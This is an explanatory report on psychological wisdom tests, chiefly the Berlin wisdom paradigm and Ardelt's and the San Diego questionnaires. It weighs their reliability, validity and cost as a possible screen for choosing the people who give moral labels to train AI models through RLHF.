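# Wisdom tests and their use in choosing people to label moral data for AI

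## What wisdom tests are and how moral raters are chosen

A wisdom test is a psychological test that gives a person a score for wisdom. The psychologists who build these tests mostly define wisdom as good judgment about hard life problems, where facts are missing, people's interests conflict and no answer is clearly correct. They largely agree that a wise person knows the limits of their own knowledge and can see a situation from several people's points of view. They agree less about compassion, which some count as part of wisdom and others treat as a separate quality that wise people often have.

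There are two kinds of wisdom tests. In a performance measure, people are given a problem and graded on their answers. In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, for instance, people think aloud about a life problem and trained scorers grade the transcript. A self-report scale is a questionnaire on which people mark how well statements describe them. Examples include Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale and the San Diego Wisdom Scale. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale is also self-report, but people answer it about one particular conflict they remember. Performance measures cost more because someone has to grade every answer. Self-report scales are cheaper, but they depend on people knowing themselves and answering candidly.

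Psychologists also distinguish general wisdom, which is insight into life at large, from personal wisdom, which is insight into one's own life. For example, a person may give a friend good advice about a family feud but mishandle their own. Tests that present other people's problems mostly measure general wisdom, while questionnaires about oneself lean toward personal wisdom.

These tests could also be used outside psychology to choose raters, the people AI companies pay to judge their models' answers. Some of those judgments are moral, such as whether an answer is harmful or which of two answers is morally better. A company could give candidates a wisdom test and accept only those who score above a cut-off, a rule this report calls a wisdom screen. Raters judge situations in strangers' lives, so general wisdom seems to be the more relevant kind.

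### From a moral label to a trained model

A moral label is a rater's recorded judgment that an act or a model's answer is right, wrong, harmful or better than another. Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on such labels, a process Coyne (2026) divides into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

First, raters compare outputs. The best documented case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how a rater saw a user's request with four to nine candidate answers. The rater gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for things such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment, and then ranked the answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking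 nine gives 36.

Second, if several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments. If two raters call an answer harmful and a third does not, a majority vote records only "harmful", while an average also reflects the third rater's judgment.

Third, the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that assigns a number to any answer. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the numbers it gives to two answers. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

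$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

and training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the chance it gave to the rater's actual choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance for A is 73%. A rater who did prefer A produces a small penalty, 0.31. A rater who preferred B produces a penalty of 1.31, and training then moves the two scores toward that rater's view.

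In the last step, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 requests and no human labels. The preferences of about 40 contractors, recorded on about 33,000 requests, therefore shaped answers to requests that none of them had rated, which is why it matters who the raters are. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and tune the language model directly on the preferences, but the labels matter just as much.

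Few of the requests that raters label ask for a moral judgment. In the InstructGPT data, raters marked only 1.1% of the reward model's training requests this way, and 6.9% as having sensitive content. Moral considerations more often affect how raters rank answers, as when one answer is kinder or more dangerous than another. Raters also have to follow instructions about what to prioritize, even if they think them unwise. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

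### How far developers still rely on human labels

Some of this work has passed from people to AI models. Since 2023, Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly on written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. The current version of these principles, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude. One stated aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Anthropic reports that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, the kind of data that human raters supply in the first step above.

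In September 2026 Anthropic still used crowd workers, through outside data-work platforms, for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. It is unclear how much of the training signal comes from these workers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, but that could include both human and AI preferences.

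The best overview of other companies, *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), is a little older. It reviews public documents on six model families from five companies, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Developers had come to rely heavily on model-generated data, and Meta described most of its training data for Llama 3 as model-generated. The 2025 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain whether or how the companies used human preferences in training.

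Human moral labels therefore remain in use in 2026, at least at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot measure their share, which has probably shrunk. This somewhat weakens the case for a wisdom screen, because screening raters doesn't affect the judgment of the people who write the principles. But a developer that needs fewer human labels can be more selective about who provides them.

### How developers choose raters

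The fullest accounts of rater selection date from 2022 and 2023. For InstructGPT, OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers to users' requests and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings of the same material, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Candidates also named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers set no cut-off for this self-reported item and made the final choice by their own judgment.

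The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, give or take 1.3 points. These figures give no sign that screening made raters more consistent. They do not show that it did harm either, since agreement is not the same as quality, and Ouyang and colleagues hired the second group for another purpose, to see whether the model would please people who had not trained it.

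Meta's procedure for Llama 2 was longer. Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe four tests:

- a timed 50-minute paper on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with a pass mark of 90% on the first part and an average score of 4 on the rest;
- 42 questions on sensitive topics, answer ranking and answer writing, on which candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria for 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the written examples;
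- 31 questions in which candidates graded and ranked answers, and had to match the team's own preferences on more than 26;
- replies to at least six prompts from a list of 18, with an average mark above 4.

Chalkidis cautions that these tests may have applied only to the people who wrote model answers, and not to those who compared them.

Both companies selected raters for careful writing and for agreement with the company. Such raters extend the developers' own judgment, one of three roles Coyne distinguishes (the others are supplying evidence and exercising authority). A candidate with better moral judgment than the developers would have lost marks wherever they disagreed. Anthropic selected raters less strictly in its 2022 work. By Chalkidis's account, it hired experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, kept the most prolific and did not filter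 them by agreement. It hoped for varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd", which refers to pooled opinions and implies nothing about how wise any one person is.

Academic datasets of moral judgment tend to use lighter checks. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from 1 to 5 of how morally acceptable 21,977 actions were, each shown with a picture of the setting. The raters were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and United Kingdom who had an approval rate above 95%, had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had passed a qualification task on how to use the labels. An approval rate records whether earlier clients accepted a person's work, so it is decent evidence of diligence but hardly any evidence of moral judgment. The researchers, who built the dataset for evaluation rather than training, still score AI models against the average of three such workers'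 ratings.

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a precedent for giving raters a psychological test. Its 186 raters had to get at least 6 of 7 qualifying questions right before writing moral rules of thumb about chatbots' replies. They also reported their politics and filled in a short form of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to concerns such as care, fairness and authority. The researchers used this information to describe the raters, a quarter of whom leaned conservative, but not to select them.

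None of these procedures includes a wisdom test, and Chalkidis reports none for any of the six model families. On the public record, wisdom screening is only a proposal, though developers now disclose so little about how they choose raters that an unpublished test is possible.

### Terms for judging a test

Examining it takes four terms from the theory of testing. The numbers in the examples are invented.

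**Correlation** is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. If five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on one test and 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, respectively, on another, the tests rank them in nearly the same order and the correlation is 0.8. Many correlations in psychology are closer to 0.3, which is a much weaker relationship. If two tests with bell-shaped scores correlate at 0.3, about 60 of every 100 people in the top half on one will also be in the top half on the other, compared with 50 if the scores were unrelated.

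**Reliability** is how far a score would stay the same with other items, scorers, occasions or problems. It usually runs from 0 to 1. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and its reliability is 0.84, a single score has a typical error of 10 × √(1 − 0.84), or 4 points. Someone who would average 62 over many sittings would then fall below a cut-off of 60 about three times in ten because of measurement error alone. A test can also be reliable in one respect and poor in another. For example, two scorers may agree closely on a person's answer to one problem, even though that person would do much worse on a different one.

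**Construct validity** is the extent to which a test measures the quality it is named after. No single number is enough to establish it, so psychologists look at how the test correlates with several others. Suppose a new wisdom test correlates at 0.7 with a vocabulary test and at 0.2 with an established wisdom test. The new test may be perfectly reliable, but the most likely explanation for these correlations is that it measures skill with words.

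A **criterion** is an outside standard for checking test scores. Wisdom researchers often use wisdom nominees, people whom others have named as wise. Suppose 20 of 100 test-takers are nominees. If scores were unrelated to nomination, about 4 nominees would be among the 20 highest scorers. If 10 are, the test measures something that other people notice. That could still be eloquence or age, so a criterion can be faulty too. For a wisdom test used to choose raters, the obvious criterion is the quality of their moral labels, but someone must first decide which labels are good.

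## The Berlin wisdom paradigm: scoring answers to life problems

The Berlin wisdom paradigm (BWP), a think-aloud test graded by trained scorers, is the oldest of the established wisdom tests. Paul Baltes, Jacqui Smith, Ursula Staudinger and their colleagues developed it at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin in the 1980s and 1990s. They were studying how the mind changes with age and wanted to know whether any mental abilities hold up or improve.

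### Wisdom as expertise about life

The Berlin group started from a dictionary definition of wisdom as sound judgment and advice in important and uncertain matters of life, and treated it as a form of expertise, like a chess player's or a physicist's. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, call the subject of this expertise the "fundamental pragmatics of life", meaning knowledge about the human condition and about how people plan, manage and make sense of a good life. It includes how people change as they age, what they owe one another, how their goals conflict, and the limits of one's own knowledge. Life problems, unlike chess, have no fixed rules or winner, so the researchers could not mark answers right or wrong and instead graded the knowledge and reasoning in them.

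In this theory, wisdom belongs to a culture as much as to any one person, and individuals are only "weak" carriers of it. Baltes and Staudinger tested the idea by letting some people discuss a problem with someone close to them, or imagine such a conversation, before answering alone. Given time to reflect after the conversation, these people scored almost one standard deviation higher than people who worked without such help. A gain of that size would lift an average person above roughly four in five others. An employer using the test would therefore have to give all applicants the same conditions, since anyone who could call a friend first would have a large advantage.

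### What happens in a session

*Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) describes the procedure in detail. An interviewer with at least two days of training follows a written script. The test-taker first practices thinking aloud while multiplying 24 by 36, naming 20 animals and recalling every left and right turn on the way to the laboratory. If they are silent for ten seconds, the interviewer asks them to keep talking. They then practice on problems that have no correct answer, such as planning a special dinner for eight or a move to another city.

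The test-taker receives the main problem on a card. One such problem concerns Joyce, a 60-year-old widow who has just completed a business degree and opened her own company. She hears that her son has been left with two small children. She could give up the business and live with him, or she could help him pay for child care. The test-taker has to draft a plan for Joyce's next two to five years and say what else they would need to know. The interviewer does not answer these requests for information, but they count as part of the response.

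Other problems call for a life review. In one, a woman who chose family over a career meets an old friend who chose the opposite, and looks back on her life. A shorter problem is about people who realise they have not achieved what they planned. In another, a good friend calls to say that he cannot go on and has decided to kill himself, and the test-taker considers what one might think about and do.

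The people in these problems are all fictitious because the Berlin group wanted to measure general rather than personal wisdom. Interviewers do not reveal the grading criteria or say that the test is about wisdom. Being told to answer wisely has lowered some people's scores.

A typist then transcribes the recording word for word. The Berlin group recruited many of its scorers through newspaper advertisements, looking for people who often gave advice and had experience evaluating texts. Scorers do not know who gave an answer or what the study is meant to show.

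They begin their training by grading seven vehicles, from a bicycle to a semi-trailer, on how well each would carry heavy cargo over a long distance. They then grade four fairy tales on quality and fantastic elements. These exercises teach them to compare each item with an ideal instead of ranking the items against one another. The trainer also warns them about common errors, such as leniency, avoiding the ends of the scale and favouring people who resemble themselves.

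Each pair of scorers then learns only one of the five criteria, so that a good general impression of an answer is less likely to raise every grade. The pair works out what an ideal answer to the problem would contain and practises on sample answers until it agrees with the project's grades and can explain them. The general training takes about five hours, and the training for all five criteria takes six to seven days. Scorers need further training for each new problem.

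Each scorer grades the answer from 1 (very little resemblance to the ideal answer) to 7 (a close match). Each of the five criteria gets two grades, and the overall score is the average across the criteria. Baltes and Staudinger generally call an answer "wise" only if it scores high on all five, for example above 5 on each.

### The five criteria

The first two criteria could apply to any kind of expertise. *Factual knowledge* covers human nature in general, including motives, emotions and mortality, as well as particular events and institutions, such as starting a family or retiring. An answer that stays with the themes already in the problem gets a 1. One that adds themes but treats them superficially gets a 4. An answer must cover a lot of ground and discuss at least two themes in depth to get a 7.

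*Procedural knowledge* means knowing how to deal with a problem, including how to weigh options, decide on goals before means, choose whom to consult and judge when advice is welcome. An answer that gives a single scenario and compares no options scores 1. To score 7, an answer needs at least two detailed scenarios, or good reasons for offering only one. Staudinger and colleagues wrote sample answers about Joyce for scorers. In the low-scoring answer, the speaker says at once that she should keep her business and that her son can find a babysitter. In the high-scoring one, the speaker suggests that Joyce try living with her son for a week or two before deciding, and adds that she could help him choose a housekeeper because she may have hired people herself.

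The remaining three criteria are meant to be specific to wisdom. *Lifespan contextualism* is the ability to see a problem in light of a person's age, culture, historical period and personal history. A passing remark that someone is still young scores a 1. The speaker in the high sample notes that women of Joyce's generation tended to be family-oriented and that starting a career at 60 is unusual, then uses both facts to work out what Joyce probably wants.

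*Value relativism* is recognizing that people have different values and being able to advise them according to their own. An answer scores 1 if it says only what the speaker would do in Joyce's position, or dictates what wives should do. The speaker in the high-scoring sample answer thinks Joyce has a duty as a grandmother but lets her set priorities based on her own goals.

Despite the name of the value relativism criterion, Baltes and Staudinger hold that some values are universal, and the manual makes awareness of such values one of the criterion's four aspects. Yet scorers may give a 7 to an answer that never mentions universal values if it covers the other three aspects thoroughly, so a high score is good evidence of tolerance but not of moral conviction.

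*Uncertainty* means knowing that nobody has all the facts or can foresee the future, and being able to act anyway. The speaker in the low sample needs no more information and sees no reason ever to reconsider, so the answer scores a 1 or a 2. An answer that discusses uncertainty sensibly but offers no way of managing it gets a 4. In the high sample, the speaker treats paying for a housekeeper as a temporary solution, because the son's wife may come back or the son may meet someone else.

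Both speakers broadly recommend that Joyce keep her business and help pay for child care. Trainers tell scorers to grade only the themes, options and reasons behind the decision, not the decision itself, so the difference in score comes from the reasoning. A moral label usually records only the decision. The high sample is also more than twice as long as the low one. Scorers learn from the fairy tales that a short text can be better than a long one, but a talkative person still has more chances to mention what scorers are looking for.

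### Grading an answer

Here is an invented answer to the friend's telephone call, shorter than most people would give:

> I'd keep him talking and find out what has happened. If he's twenty and his girlfriend has left him, he can't see yet that it will pass, but if he's eighty and his wife has died, I couldn't honestly tell him it will. I'd ask if he's alone and whether I could come over, or if there's someone he would rather see. I think life is worth living, but he may not feel that now. I can't tell over the phone how serious he is, so I'd call for help even if it makes him angry.

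Two scorers for each criterion might grade it as follows.

| Criterion | Grades | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 3 and 2 | Mentions heartbreak and bereavement, but says little about why people become suicidal |
| Procedural knowledge | 4 and 3 | Offers several steps and involves other people, but plans nothing beyond that night |
| Lifespan contextualism | 4 and 3 | Links the friend's age to what a loss means, but goes no further |
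| Value relativism | 3 and 2 | Separates the speaker's view of life from the friend's, in a single sentence |
| Uncertainty | 3 and 3 | Admits ignorance and acts anyway, but doesn't consider how the plan might go wrong |

The ten grades add up to 30, so the answer scores 3.0, which is fairly ordinary. *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) reports an average of 2.62, with a standard deviation of 1.02, for a comparison group from the general public in Austria who were given the shorter life-review problem. Clinical psychologists, who discuss such problems in their work, averaged 3.8 across two Berlin studies.

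If the Austrian scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in 100 would average above 5, and fewer still would exceed 5 on every criterion. A company that applied the Berlin group's standard would hire almost nobody. It would have to set a much lower cut-off and choose people who gave better answers than most, even if those answers fell short of the Berlin standard for wisdom.

### How far scorers agree

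Baltes and Staudinger call the reliability of the grading very satisfactory. When adults retook the test after 12 months, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.65 to 0.94.

Graders agreed less in the Austrian study. Ten students, trained according to the manual, graded the transcripts. The grades of the two students in each pair correlated at 0.72 for procedural knowledge, 0.68 for factual knowledge, 0.61 for value relativism, 0.53 for uncertainty and 0.47 for lifespan contextualism. Uncertainty and lifespan contextualism, where agreement was lowest, are two of the three criteria that are supposed to set wisdom apart from other expertise. Glück and colleagues note that earlier studies found better agreement, and suggest that students may be worse at this work than middle-aged academics.

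The total score is more dependable than any single grade, because errors partly cancel out. Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability based on how well the parts of a test agree, was 0.85 for the ten grades together. A standard formula predicts what happens to a reliability $\alpha$ when a test keeps only a fraction $n$ of its parts:

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \frac{n\alpha}{1+(n-1)\alpha}$$

With one scorer per criterion instead of two, $n$ is 0.5 and reliability falls from 0.85 to about 0.74. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the typical error in a person's score grows from 0.39 to 0.51 points, so more applicants would end up on the wrong side of a cut-off.

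Even the 0.85 figure is less reassuring than it looks, because all ten grades came from one answer to one problem. Correlations between scorers also ignore differences in severity. Two scorers' grades correlate perfectly even if one scorer always grades a point lower than the other. This doesn't matter when the same ten people grade everyone, but a company with several panels and a fixed cut-off could reject applicants because they were assigned a strict panel.

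### The cost of testing 1,000 applicants

Giving one problem to each of 1,000 applicants would require 10,000 grades, one from each of ten scorers per applicant. As a rough guess, the practice tasks and the problem would take 45 minutes, transcription would take 40, and each scorer would spend five minutes on a transcript. That makes 135 minutes of work per applicant, or 2,250 hours in all. Training the scorers and a few interviewers would add 150 to 200 hours. The total is about 2,400 hours, or 60 forty-hour weeks for one person.

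If each of the ten students who graded the Austrian study's 94 transcripts received the €300 that Glück and colleagues report, grading cost about €32 per transcript. At that rate, grading 1,000 applicants would cost about €32,000. Such costs limit university researchers. The Austrian team interviewed 170 people but transcribed only 94 of the interviews to save money. A large AI company could easily afford this, and speech-recognition software would now do most of the transcription. A language model might also do the grading, though the company would first have to check its grades against those of trained scorers.

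Researchers have looked for versions that take less work. Glück and colleagues report that they tried collecting written answers and using fewer scorers in earlier studies, but "neither worked well". Multiple-choice tests would take even less work. The Berlin group was already working in 1994 on a measure of whether people recognise wise answers. In *Measuring Wisdom*, Glück (2017) describes her own group's unsuccessful attempts at multiple-choice tests. She suspects that many more people can pick the wisest answer from a list than can produce a wise answer themselves.

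The failure of the multiple-choice versions is relevant to a company hiring raters, because raters also spend much of their time picking the best of several answers. If most people can recognise a wise answer, the company may gain little by hiring only those who can compose one. This is speculative, since Glück suggests that most people can recognise wise answers as an interpretation of tests that did not work, and the answers that raters compare may be much closer in quality than the options on a test.

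### When experience lowers the score

A flaw in the suicide problem is that relevant experience can lower a person's score. According to Glück, people with such experience sometimes concentrate on concrete ways to keep the caller alive and say little about how circumstances and values vary or what remains uncertain.

A crisis-line volunteer might talk only about keeping the friend on the phone, finding out where he is and getting someone to him quickly. Scorers might give this answer 5 for procedural knowledge, 3 for factual knowledge, 2 for uncertainty and 1 for each of the other two criteria. The average is 2.4, well below the 3.0 for the amateur's answer above.

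Glück's remedy is to stress that people should talk about what one *could* consider and do, not what one *should*. The wording of the life-review problem has changed in the same way. It contained "should" in the 1994 manual and the 2000 article, but Austrian participants in the 2013 study heard "could". The change encourages people to discuss a wider range of considerations, which gives them a fairer chance to show what they know. The scoring criteria are the same, however, so someone who thinks only the urgent part is worth discussing will still do badly, even though a company that needs people to label conversations about self-harm might want that person.

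### Wise answers and wise people

In a 2004 critique of the whole approach, Monika Ardelt argued, as Glück recounts it, that wisdom rests more on personality than on knowledge. Everyone knows many wise proverbs and maxims, but this knowledge becomes wisdom only when people have absorbed it through experience and live by it. An intelligent person could give an excellent answer about a stranger's troubles and then behave foolishly when facing the same situation themselves. On this view, the BWP measures intellectual knowledge and can't identify wise people.

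Baltes and Kunzmann (2004), in *The Two Faces of Wisdom*, replied that there are several legitimate ways to study wisdom. Their own approach owes more to Western philosophy and treats wisdom as a body of expert knowledge and judgment. Another, which they consider closer to Asian traditions, looks for wisdom in wise people and what they produce. They think wise people only approximate wisdom. Baltes (2004) gives two examples of this in *Wisdom as Orchestration of Mind and Virtue*, a book he was then writing. People name Confucius and Solomon as wise until someone brings up Confucius's harshness and Solomon's ruthlessness.

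Baltes and Kunzmann also rejected the charge that they had reduced wisdom to "cold" cognition. They held that emotions, motives and social life belong to wisdom as its antecedents, correlates and consequences.

That is a fair defence of the theory but a weaker one of the test, because scorers grade none of those things directly. Four years earlier, Baltes and Staudinger had considered adding a sixth criterion, whether people use their wisdom for their own good and that of others, because the existing five might not make this explicit enough. The Austrian scorers in 2013 still used the original five.

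Glück gives an example that supports Ardelt's view. She remembers interviewing a man in his thirties whose answers sounded very wise. He seemed highly intelligent and had an excellent idea of what the interviewers wanted to hear, but she doubted he would act half as wisely if the problem were real.

Ardelt's objection matters less for choosing raters than for identifying wise people, since a company has little stake in how its raters treat their families. But raters work mostly unobserved, and an hour of impressive talk is weak evidence that someone will be as careful across hundreds of cases.

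Some researchers have tried to make the problems more lifelike. In a 2013 study that Glück describes, Thomas and Kunzmann replaced written problems with videos of real young couples discussing serious conflicts in their marriages. Scorers applied the same five criteria. People gave wiser answers to the videos than to the written problems.

Staudinger and her colleague Mickler developed the Bremen wisdom paradigm, published in 2008, which measures personal wisdom. People think aloud about what they are like as a friend: how they typically behave, how they cope with difficult situations, what their strengths and weaknesses are, and why they act as they do. The five criteria mirror the Berlin ones: self-knowledge, strategies for growth and self-regulation, awareness of one's ties to other people and circumstances, self-criticism balanced by self-esteem, and tolerance of ambiguity. Two scorers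 again grade each criterion, so the Bremen version saves no labour. It also still depends on what people say about their conduct.

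## Ardelt's scale and the San Diego scale: wisdom by questionnaire

Ardelt argued against the Berlin group that wisdom lies in personality. If so, a test should measure what people are like rather than what they know, and the cheapest way to do that is to ask them. Ardelt, a sociologist at the University of Florida, had already published such a questionnaire in 2003, the year before her critique. Her Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale (3D-WS) is probably the most widely used measure of wisdom, according to Glück. The San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE) followed in 2017. A company could give either questionnaire to 1,000 applicants at almost no cost.

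### How Ardelt built her scale

In Ardelt's theory, wisdom has three parts, and only people who are high in all three count as wise. The *cognitive* part is a desire to understand life and know the truth, even when it is unflattering. The *reflective* part is a willingness to look at events from several sides and to see oneself as others do, which helps people learn from their mistakes instead of blaming someone else. The *affective* part is compassion for other people, without contempt or indifference.

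Ardelt collected 140 candidate statements from existing personality questionnaires and wrote 18 more. Five experts sorted the statements into the three parts, and she kept the 90 that at least four experts had put in the same part. She gave these to 180 older adults and used their answers to remove weak statements, such as those that nearly everyone answered alike or that correlated poorly with the rest of their part, which left 39. The sorting shows that the statements fit Ardelt's definitions, and the statistics show that those within each part correlate with one another. Neither step compares the statements with how wisely people behave.

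| Part | Statements | Worded as unwise | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 14 | 14 | "Ignorance is bliss"; "You can classify almost all people as either honest or crooked" |
| Reflective | 12 | 7 | "Things often go wrong for me by no fault of my own"; "I always try to look at all sides of a problem" |
| Affective | 13 | 10 | "I am annoyed by unhappy people who just feel sorry for themselves"; "Sometimes I feel a real compassion for everyone" |

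People rate 24 of the statements from "definitely true of myself" to "not true of myself" and the other 15 from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each answer earns 1 to 5 points, with 5 for strongly rejecting an unwise statement or fully endorsing a wise one. The score is an average, so it also runs from 1 to 5.

Ardelt's rule is that a wise person must be high in all three parts, but someone can get a high average despite a low score in one. A person who gives the wisest possible answer to every cognitive and reflective statement but averages only 2 on the affective ones, because they find most people tiresome, gets an overall score of 4.0. Wisdom nominees in the Austrian study by Glück and colleagues averaged 3.82. A company that wanted compassionate raters would have to set a separate minimum for each part.

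The cognitive statements also cover less than the name suggests. All 14 describe a liking for simple ideas or a reluctance to think hard, so the score reflects whether people say they enjoy thinking about difficult questions. A problem like Joyce's in the BWP tests more directly whether they are good at it.

### Why most of the statements are unwise

Almost anyone will agree that they try to look at all sides of a problem, so Ardelt worded 31 of the 39 statements negatively. The theory was that an unwise person may agree that ignorance is bliss without noticing that the answer is unflattering. Later studies have produced conflicting results on whether this stops people from presenting themselves too favourably, and Glück noted in 2017 that researchers had hardly tested the technique in any other way.

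Negative wording has a drawback, because a person can reject an unwise statement without holding the wise view. A humble person who accepts their share of the blame may reject "Things often go wrong for me by no fault of my own", but so may a conceited person who thinks things never go wrong for them, and both earn 5 points.

Glück and colleagues suspect that the negative statements also demand more reasoning, since people have to disagree with them to express a positive view. They found that scores on the cognitive and reflective parts correlated at about 0.3 with scores on a test of abstract reasoning. But scores on the affective part did not correlate with reasoning, although ten of its 13 statements are negative. A simpler explanation for the correlations is that people who reason well also like to think and to consider different points of view.

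### How consistent the answers are

Ardelt reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.71 to 0.85 for the three parts, which most psychologists consider acceptable to good. When people took the test again ten months later, their two scores correlated at 0.85, so their views of themselves were evidently stable. This matters for hiring because a company would not want its decision to depend on when someone took the test. But stable scores can still be inaccurate, since a vain person can consistently overrate themselves.

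The affective part is less internally consistent than the other two. In the Austrian study its alpha was 0.61, against 0.74 for the cognitive part and 0.77 for the reflective part. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, because Ardelt, a native speaker of German, supplied the German version. Glück and colleagues could not trace the problem to any one statement either. The answers fell into at least three groups: dislike of people, lack of interest in their troubles, and the three positively worded statements about warmth. A person can easily have one of these attitudes without the others, since someone who dislikes crowds of strangers may still sit up all night with a friend.

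In 2017, Ardelt and researchers at the University of California San Diego shortened the scale to 12 statements, four for each part. *Personal Growth and Well-Being in the Time of COVID* used this version and reported an alpha of 0.81. This is surprisingly high, because the full scale had an alpha of 0.86 in Austria, and by the standard formula for shortened tests, cutting 39 statements to 12 should reduce that to about 0.65. The samples differed, but the alpha is probably higher than predicted because the 12 remaining statements resemble one another more than the original 39 did. A short scale can become more consistent this way by covering less of the concept of wisdom it was designed to measure.

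### Whether there really are three parts

Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If Ardelt is right, her statements should form three groups, and people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. In her own data they did. The reflective part correlated at 0.41 to 0.50 with the other two, which correlated with each other at only 0.30 to 0.33. Ardelt took this as a sign that reflection fosters both understanding and compassion, but the correlations would look the same if understanding and compassion made people more reflective.

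Other researchers have had trouble finding the same groups. García-Campayo, del Hoyo and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Wisdom Structure*, analysed answers from 624 people in Spain. In the half of the sample they examined first, they did not find Ardelt's structure in either the 39-item or the 12-item version, and many statements belonged to more than one group. They then made a new short version from the statements that had worked best, and this did yield three parts in the other half. Even then, a single general factor accounted for just 53% of what the answers had in common. They concluded that the scale does not essentially measure one thing, which makes a single pass mark hard to interpret.

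Adaptations elsewhere group the questions differently. A Polish version has four parts. A Korean version has three, but different ones: cognitive flexibility, acceptance of different viewpoints, and a blend of empathy and modesty.

For *Validation of the Moroccan Three-dimensional Wisdom Scale (3D-WS)*, Allouani, Zenjari and colleagues (2025) surveyed 404 adults, 93% of whom had a university degree. They used the answers of 100 people to choose statements and those of the other 304 to check the result. They kept only 15 of the 39 statements. Some of the rejected ones were too abstract, and some of the negative ones confused people in Moroccan Arabic. Alpha was 0.78 for the reflective part, 0.66 for the cognitive part and 0.57 for the affective part, again the weakest. The three-part model scored 0.88 on a common index of fit, for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. The score rose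 to 0.91 after they allowed for extra overlap between three pairs of statements.

How the researchers interpret the answers matters more than these figures. One of the surviving cognitive statements says that most people are either honest or cheats. Ardelt treats agreement with it as a sign of simplistic thinking. Allouani and colleagues see it as practical discernment, useful in a society where people have many obligations and must quickly decide whom to trust. They read agreement with "Sometimes I do not feel sorry when others suffer" as a sensible limit on compassion. Under Ardelt's scoring, someone with this kind of wisdom would lose points for it. If the scoring were reversed for Morocco, an answer that counted as wise there would count as foolish in the United States. Researchers cannot use statistics to determine which interpretation is right, so a company that hires raters in many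 countries would have to choose a conception of wisdom before it could compare their scores.

### How the San Diego scale came about

The psychologist Michael Thomas, the psychiatrist Dilip Jeste and their colleagues at UC San Diego looked for what existing definitions of wisdom had in common, rather than starting from one theory. Jeste's group had first surveyed 30 experts, asking them to rate 53 statements about wisdom, intelligence and spirituality. A later review by the group found 23 definitions of wisdom in scientific journals. From the review, the group identified the six components that researchers mention most often and linked each to particular brain regions.

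This approach has the advantage that no single researcher's taste decides what counts as wisdom. Compassion and other pro-social attitudes, for example, appeared in 21 of the 23 definitions. But researchers read one another's work, so those 21 definitions are not all independent.

The scale itself appeared in *A new scale for assessing wisdom based on common domains*. The team tried it on 524 residents of San Diego County aged 25 to 104, who also filled in two older wisdom questionnaires. Most were white and had some college education. The 24 statements formed six parts of four statements each:

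- pro-social behaviours, such as treating others as one would like to be treated;
- emotional regulation, such as recovering well from emotional stress;
- self-reflection, originally called insight, such as taking time to reflect on one's thoughts;
- acceptance of diverse perspectives, originally called tolerance for divergent values, such as enjoying learning about other cultures;
- decisiveness, such as having no trouble making decisions;
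- social advising, such as being told by others that one gives good advice.

People rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), the scoring reverses the unwise ones, and the total is an average.

The researchers had hoped to measure general knowledge of life and social decision-making, but the statements captured only part of it, so they renamed that component "social advising". The questionnaire also covers another component more narrowly than the theory does. UC San Diego's *Researchers Develop New Tool to Assess Individual's Level of Wisdom* (2017) lists the ability to deal with uncertainty and ambiguity as one of the six components, but the decisiveness statements cover only making decisions easily and on time. In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, managing uncertainty means acting while recognising what one doesn't know, and the decisiveness statements don't measure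 that recognition.

None of the scale's statements is about knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, a widely accepted part of wisdom. Some come close to penalising it. A wise person, like a timid one, could say that they often don't know what to tell someone who wants advice, or that they would rather let another person decide when they are uncertain, but either answer loses points.

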